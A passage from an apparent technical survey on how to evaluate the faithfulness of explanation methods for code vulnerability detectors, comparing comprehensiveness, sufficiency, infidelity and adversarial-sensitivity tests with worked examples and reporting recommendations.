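In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) do not use probabilities. They train a surrogate on a closed model's prompts and responses to recognise which sentences belong together, then use it to train a second network that attributes a given part of a response to sentences in the prompt. They describe these attributions as observational rather than causal. Applied to code, such a method might link the word "overflow" in a reason to a `memcpy` call because the two often occur together, even if the call had no effect on the verdict. Editing the call and running the closed model again would show whether the call affected the verdict.

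## When the tests disagree

Two accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, even if both run without error on the same detector. In an invented snippet, only three tokens, A, B and C, affect the score for "vulnerable". The full snippet scores 0.90. It scores 0.88 without A and 0.60 without C, while A alone scores 0.55 and C alone scores 0.10. One explainer highlights A and another highlights C. C does better on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the score by 0.30, compared with 0.02 for A. A does better on sufficiency, where a smaller drop is better, because keeping only A lowers the score by 0.35, compared with 0.80 for C.

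### Tokens that replace or need each other

A and B could be the calls to `strcpy` and `strcat` from the heuristic search example, where either call can make up for the other. C could be the size of the buffer they write to. The size adds about 0.3 when a copying call is present, but very little without one.

Both tests are correct here. The detector still gives the warning without `strcpy` as long as `strcat` is there, and `strcpy` alone brings the detector much closer to giving it.

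Highlighting more tokens doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose B alone also scores 0.55, and A with C scores 0.88, the same as B with C.

| Highlighted tokens | Score without them | Score with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| A and C | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

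Highlighting both calls is now best on comprehensiveness, and highlighting one call with the size is best on sufficiency.

*Lost in Interpretation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models that explain their answers about non-English text in English. The evidence they cite can support the label well by itself without being necessary, because the model could have reached the same label from other cues. (Its tables print sufficiency with higher as better, so a reader has to reverse the direction before comparing.)

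The conflict also occurs with real explainers. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares four explanations of a classifier's prediction for one sentence from a film review. LIME came last on sufficiency but first on a test that counts how many top tokens one has to erase before the label flips. An explainer that scores each word by the effect of omitting it came first on sufficiency and last on the flip test.

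### Infidelity as a third test

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the choice of tokens. Infidelity, which dates from 2019, also uses the size of their scores. It checks whether the scores predict how far the output changes:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of token scores, $s$ is the detector's score for the predicted class, and $I$ is a random change to the input $x$. If each token is coded as 1 when present and 0 when missing, $\phi^{\top} I$ is the sum of the removed tokens' scores. The formula squares the difference between that sum and the actual fall in $s$, then averages over many changes, so a perfect explanation scores 0.

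The result depends on which changes the tester draws. In the example, removing A or B alone lowers the score by 0.02, and removing C alone lowers it by 0.30. Removing A and B together lowers it by 0.80, and removing either other pair lowers it by 0.35. The table gives the infidelity of two explanations under each choice.

| Scores for A, B and C | One token removed at a time | Two tokens removed at a time |
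|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.30 | 0 | 0.193 |
| 0.40, 0.40, −0.05 | 0.137 | 0 |

Each explanation is perfect under one choice and poor under the other. The buffer size is the most important token in the first explanation but has a slightly negative score in the second. So two studies that make different choices could measure infidelity for the same explainers and detector and still rank the explainers differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists dependence on this choice as the main limitation of infidelity.

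Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two tests rank-non-equivalent if at least one model output has two explanations that the tests rank in strictly opposite orders. They use one small model with four features to prove that every pair of tests among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness is rank-non-equivalent. When scores are rescaled so that the full input scores 1, removing each feature alone lowers the score by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The removal tests use the top two features of each explanation.

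| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation does best on one test because the features interact. Removing feature 1 or feature 2 alone lowers the model's score the most, but the score is only 0.05 when they are the only features present. The disagreement doesn't come from strange behaviour in the model, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

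### Three choices inside every test

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in a common form and find that each one combines three choices.

Tests can differ in their comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which the tester runs the model. For the explanation that highlights A, comprehensiveness uses the snippet with only B and C, and sufficiency uses the snippet with only A. AOPC for comprehensiveness repeats the comprehensiveness comparison at several values of $k$.

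The tests also differ in what counts as a favourable response. A large fall in the detector's score is good under comprehensiveness and bad under sufficiency. Under infidelity, a fall of any size is good if it matches the prediction from the explanation.

Tests also differ in how they combine results. Most take an average, but faithfulness correlation takes the Pearson correlation between predicted and observed falls. Doubling every token score leaves that correlation unchanged but usually changes the infidelity. An average can hide a small group of snippets on which the explainer fails badly.

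The scheme covers highlighted tokens and token scores for a fixed model. It doesn't cover ROAR, which trains a new model, or explanations written as readable rules or reasons.

### Choosing a test by claim and use

Shanklin and colleagues argue from this that the tests mostly disagree because they check different claims. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and a tester can judge accuracy only against a definite claim. A highlighted `strcpy` is ambiguous because it could mean that the verdict depends on the call, that the call is enough for the verdict, or that removing it would change the score by a stated amount. A tester therefore has to justify the choice of test by the explanation's claim and intended use.

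Their main example comes from lending. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when both are present, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method based on Shapley values splits the joint effect and assigns 2 to each interacting factor. A notice with room for two reasons then names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If one purpose of the notice is to help applicants find errors in their records, this counts against splitting the effect.

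Measuring each factor's individual effect isn't always better. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. The same is true of `strcpy` and `strcat` above. Shanklin and colleagues don't say how a lender should treat joint effects, so their argument narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it.

When the test is chosen to match the explanation's use, someone who has already seen the results can usually find a use that suits the test their explainer passed. Naming the use and the test beforehand prevents this. A test that matches the use can still be unreliable. For example, if zero vectors make a detector behave erratically, comprehensiveness measured with zero vectors is unreliable even when dependence is the right claim to test.

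### Are the metrics too unreliable to use?

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) think the metrics themselves are the problem. They trained decision trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. The path through a tree shows which pixels determined its output, so they treated explanations built from that path as perfect and expected four fidelity metrics to give them perfect scores.

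None of the four metrics gave perfect scores. On images with a black background, faithfulness correlation averaged 0.79, where 1 is perfect, an image version of AOPC averaged 0.22, and infidelity ranged from 0 to 481. On textured backgrounds, where replaced pixels stand out more, faithfulness correlation fell to 0.30 and infidelity averaged about 86 million. The paper concludes that current metrics are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

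The explanations were perfect only in that they named the pixels on the path. They weighted those pixels by an impurity criterion, which measures how well a split sorts the data. Such weights needn't predict how the output changes, so they can score poorly on infidelity. A perfect explanation also needn't produce an average fall in output of 1. The drop from 0.79 to 0.30 is harder to dismiss, because the explanations were made the same way throughout. It is a reason to distrust absolute values on damaged inputs. But the experiment gave each image only one explanation, so it doesn't show that the metrics would rank a good explanation below a bad one.

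*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which concerns health applications, leaves out fidelity metrics that have not been validated. It includes a robustness metric, but a stable explainer can still be unfaithful.

### Testing the tests

A less drastic response is to find out which metrics can recognise a faithful explanation. Chan and colleagues define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

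$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

where $u \succ v$ means that $u$ really is more faithful, and $u \succ_F v$ that metric $F$ rates it higher. Since nobody knows which explanation is more faithful, they assumed that an explainer's output beats random scores. They built 8,000 such pairs for each of three text datasets and two classifiers. For BERT, comprehensiveness chose the explainer's output in 76.7% of pairs, sufficiency in 73.6% and the flip test in 67.6%. They recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need few runs of the model.

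A fourth metric, which measures only whether removing the top token flips the label, reached 8.1%. Much of the shortfall comes from counting ties as failures of the metric. Two explanations tie when neither removal flips the label.

The assumption about random scores is a bigger problem for detectors. Earlier experiments on VulDeePecker data and on language models found explainers that did no better than random choice, or worse. A metric that correctly scored such explainers at or below random would get a low diagnosticity. LIME and the explainer that omits single words also choose tokens by the effect of removing them, which gives them an advantage in any removal test.

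Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid the assumption by editing language models. They edit one model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so each model's explanation is unfaithful to the other model. All seven metrics they tested for written explanations often failed to beat a random baseline. Metrics with continuous scores did better than those that return only yes or no. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, two yes-or-no metrics disagreed on 48.3% of the samples in one question-answering dataset, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

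The same design would suit detectors. A tester could plant two different harmless patterns in two copies of a detector, so that both flag the same snippet for different reasons. A good metric should then rate each copy's own pattern as the better explanation. This would show whether the metric works on code with the chosen removal operator, which can't be learned from results on film reviews.

### Adversarial sensitivity

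Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, want to replace removal as the main test. They object that it treats tokens as independent and produces unnatural inputs. Their test starts with a small edit that changes the model's label, such as a synonym, a misspelling or a different place name. Because the model decided differently, they argue, a faithful explanation should differ too. They measure the distance between the explanations before and after the edit as

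$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is a form of Kendall's rank correlation that can handle inputs with different tokens. A distance of 0 means the same order and 1 means the reverse order. The table gives results for BERT on short film-review sentences.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Distance after word / character / name edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.74 / 0.75 / 0.86 |
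| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.18 / 0.04 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.67 / 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.55 / 0.52 |

Gradient × input does badly on removal and well on adversarial sensitivity, while the plain gradient does the opposite. LIME does well on both.

Like removal tests, these distances need a random control. Two unrelated rankings have a correlation near 0 and therefore a distance near 0.5, so random scores would do about as well as Integrated Gradients and far better than the gradient.

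The sign of the scores may also produce a large distance. Manna and Sett explain whichever label the model predicts, so the explained class changes when the label does. With two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so an explainer with signed scores can nearly reverse its ranking even if its estimate of how each token affects the two classes stays the same. This would fit the results on news topics, where there are more than two classes and every explainer except the gradient has lower distances. On a vulnerability detector, the tester should explain the "vulnerable" class both times.

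Even then, it may be wrong to require a large distance. Suppose renaming one variable flips the verdict on a 50-token snippet, and a faithful explainer moves that token from first to last in its ranking and leaves the other 49 in order. Only 49 of the 1,225 pairs change order, so $d$ is 0.04.

Manna and Sett call the test necessary but not sufficient. The example suggests that a high distance isn't necessary either. Edits that flip a detector's label are still useful for checking a specific prediction, such as the direction in which the renamed token's score should change.

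### A developer looking for artefacts

A developer who wants to clean up a training set needs to know every feature that can drive a verdict, including features that others currently mask. Suppose A is the buffer name `buf` and B is a comment that also correlates with the label. Comprehensiveness for `buf` alone is 0.02. A developer who looks only at that score will remove the comment from the data but leave the name, and the next detector can rely on the name instead.

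Sufficiency and joint removal would both expose `buf`. To confirm its effect, the developer has to delete the comment and then rename the buffer, which should lower the score from 0.88 to about 0.10. Renaming the buffer with the comment still in place would hardly change the score. ROAR is more useful here than in an audit of a finished detector, because the developer wants to know which features a new detector could use as replacements. Overlap with the vulnerable lines matters little, since an artefact may lie on any line.

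For a developer, missing an artefact is worse than following a false lead, which only takes some extra runs. The developer can therefore follow up evidence too weak to justify a published claim.

### An analyst with one alert

An analyst deciding whether to investigate, repair or dismiss one warning can learn little about the flagged function from an explainer's average over thousands of snippets. The analyst can get better evidence by removing the highlighted tokens from that function and comparing the drop in the detector's score with the drops from removing random sets of tokens, as in Basu and Chakraborty's procedure. If the highlight suggests a repair, the analyst can make it and run the detector again. When a function calls both `strcpy` and `strcat`, replacing only the first may leave the warning in place, so it helps to test replacing both together.

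The most harmful mistake is to dismiss a real vulnerability because the highlights fall on harmless code. Even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't justify that, because a detector can flag a function for its variable names and the function can still be dangerous. For triage, the analyst also needs to know how often this explainer's highlights point to the flaw, which line coverage and crash tests measure.

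### An auditor who is asked to accept a rule

A company might tell an auditor that its detector flags copies that lack a length check. This is a claim about all code in some range, so removal scores for individual snippets can't establish it. The auditor needs snippets for which this rule and its likely alternatives predict different results, edits that add and remove the check, and code that the company didn't use to write the rule.

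How the results are combined matters most in this case. In the earlier example, agreement averaged 95.5% overall but was 10% on the decisive snippets. An auditor should therefore look at the worst result among the important groups, such as long functions or code from new projects, and set the minimum acceptable result in advance.

Accepting a false rule does more harm than rejecting a true one, because other people will act on the false rule, while a rejection mainly leads to more testing. The company also has a reason to pick the metric that makes its rule look best, so the auditor should choose the tests. Rule agreement on a fresh sample may be enough for a narrower claim about one project's current code.

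### What to report

Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. When two explainers disagree, Sarpong and Commey first check that both explain the same output in the same units, then compare the baselines, and then rerun each method with more computation to see whether its scores stop changing. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement between the methods.

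For a vulnerability detector, a published result should state:

- the class explained, with separate results for "vulnerable" and "safe" predictions, since a "safe" verdict may rest on something absent
- $k$, as a number of tokens and as a share of the input the detector actually received
- the removal operator, and whether the detector's training included inputs altered in that way
- the random control, with the number of draws and any matching by token type
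- an interval for the difference from the control, because an interval for the fall alone doesn't show that the explainer beat chance
- the dataset and the version of the detector, including how the tester selected the snippets
- the claim that the evidence supports, including the edits it covers and, as Madsen and colleagues require, how large an error it allows if it predicts the size of an effect.

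Here is an invented example of a reported result: "We tested LIME on 400 functions from the Fan dataset that the detector labelled vulnerable. Masking the ten tokens LIME ranked highest, a median of 4% of the input, lowered the score for 'vulnerable' by 0.31. Masking ten random tokens, averaged over 50 draws per function, lowered it by 0.06, a difference of 0.25 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.28). Keeping only the top ten tokens lowered the score by 0.52. The detector was not trained on masked code. On these functions, masking the top tokens affects the detector's score much more than masking random ones, but the top tokens alone don't reproduce that score. We did not test whether they mark the vulnerability."
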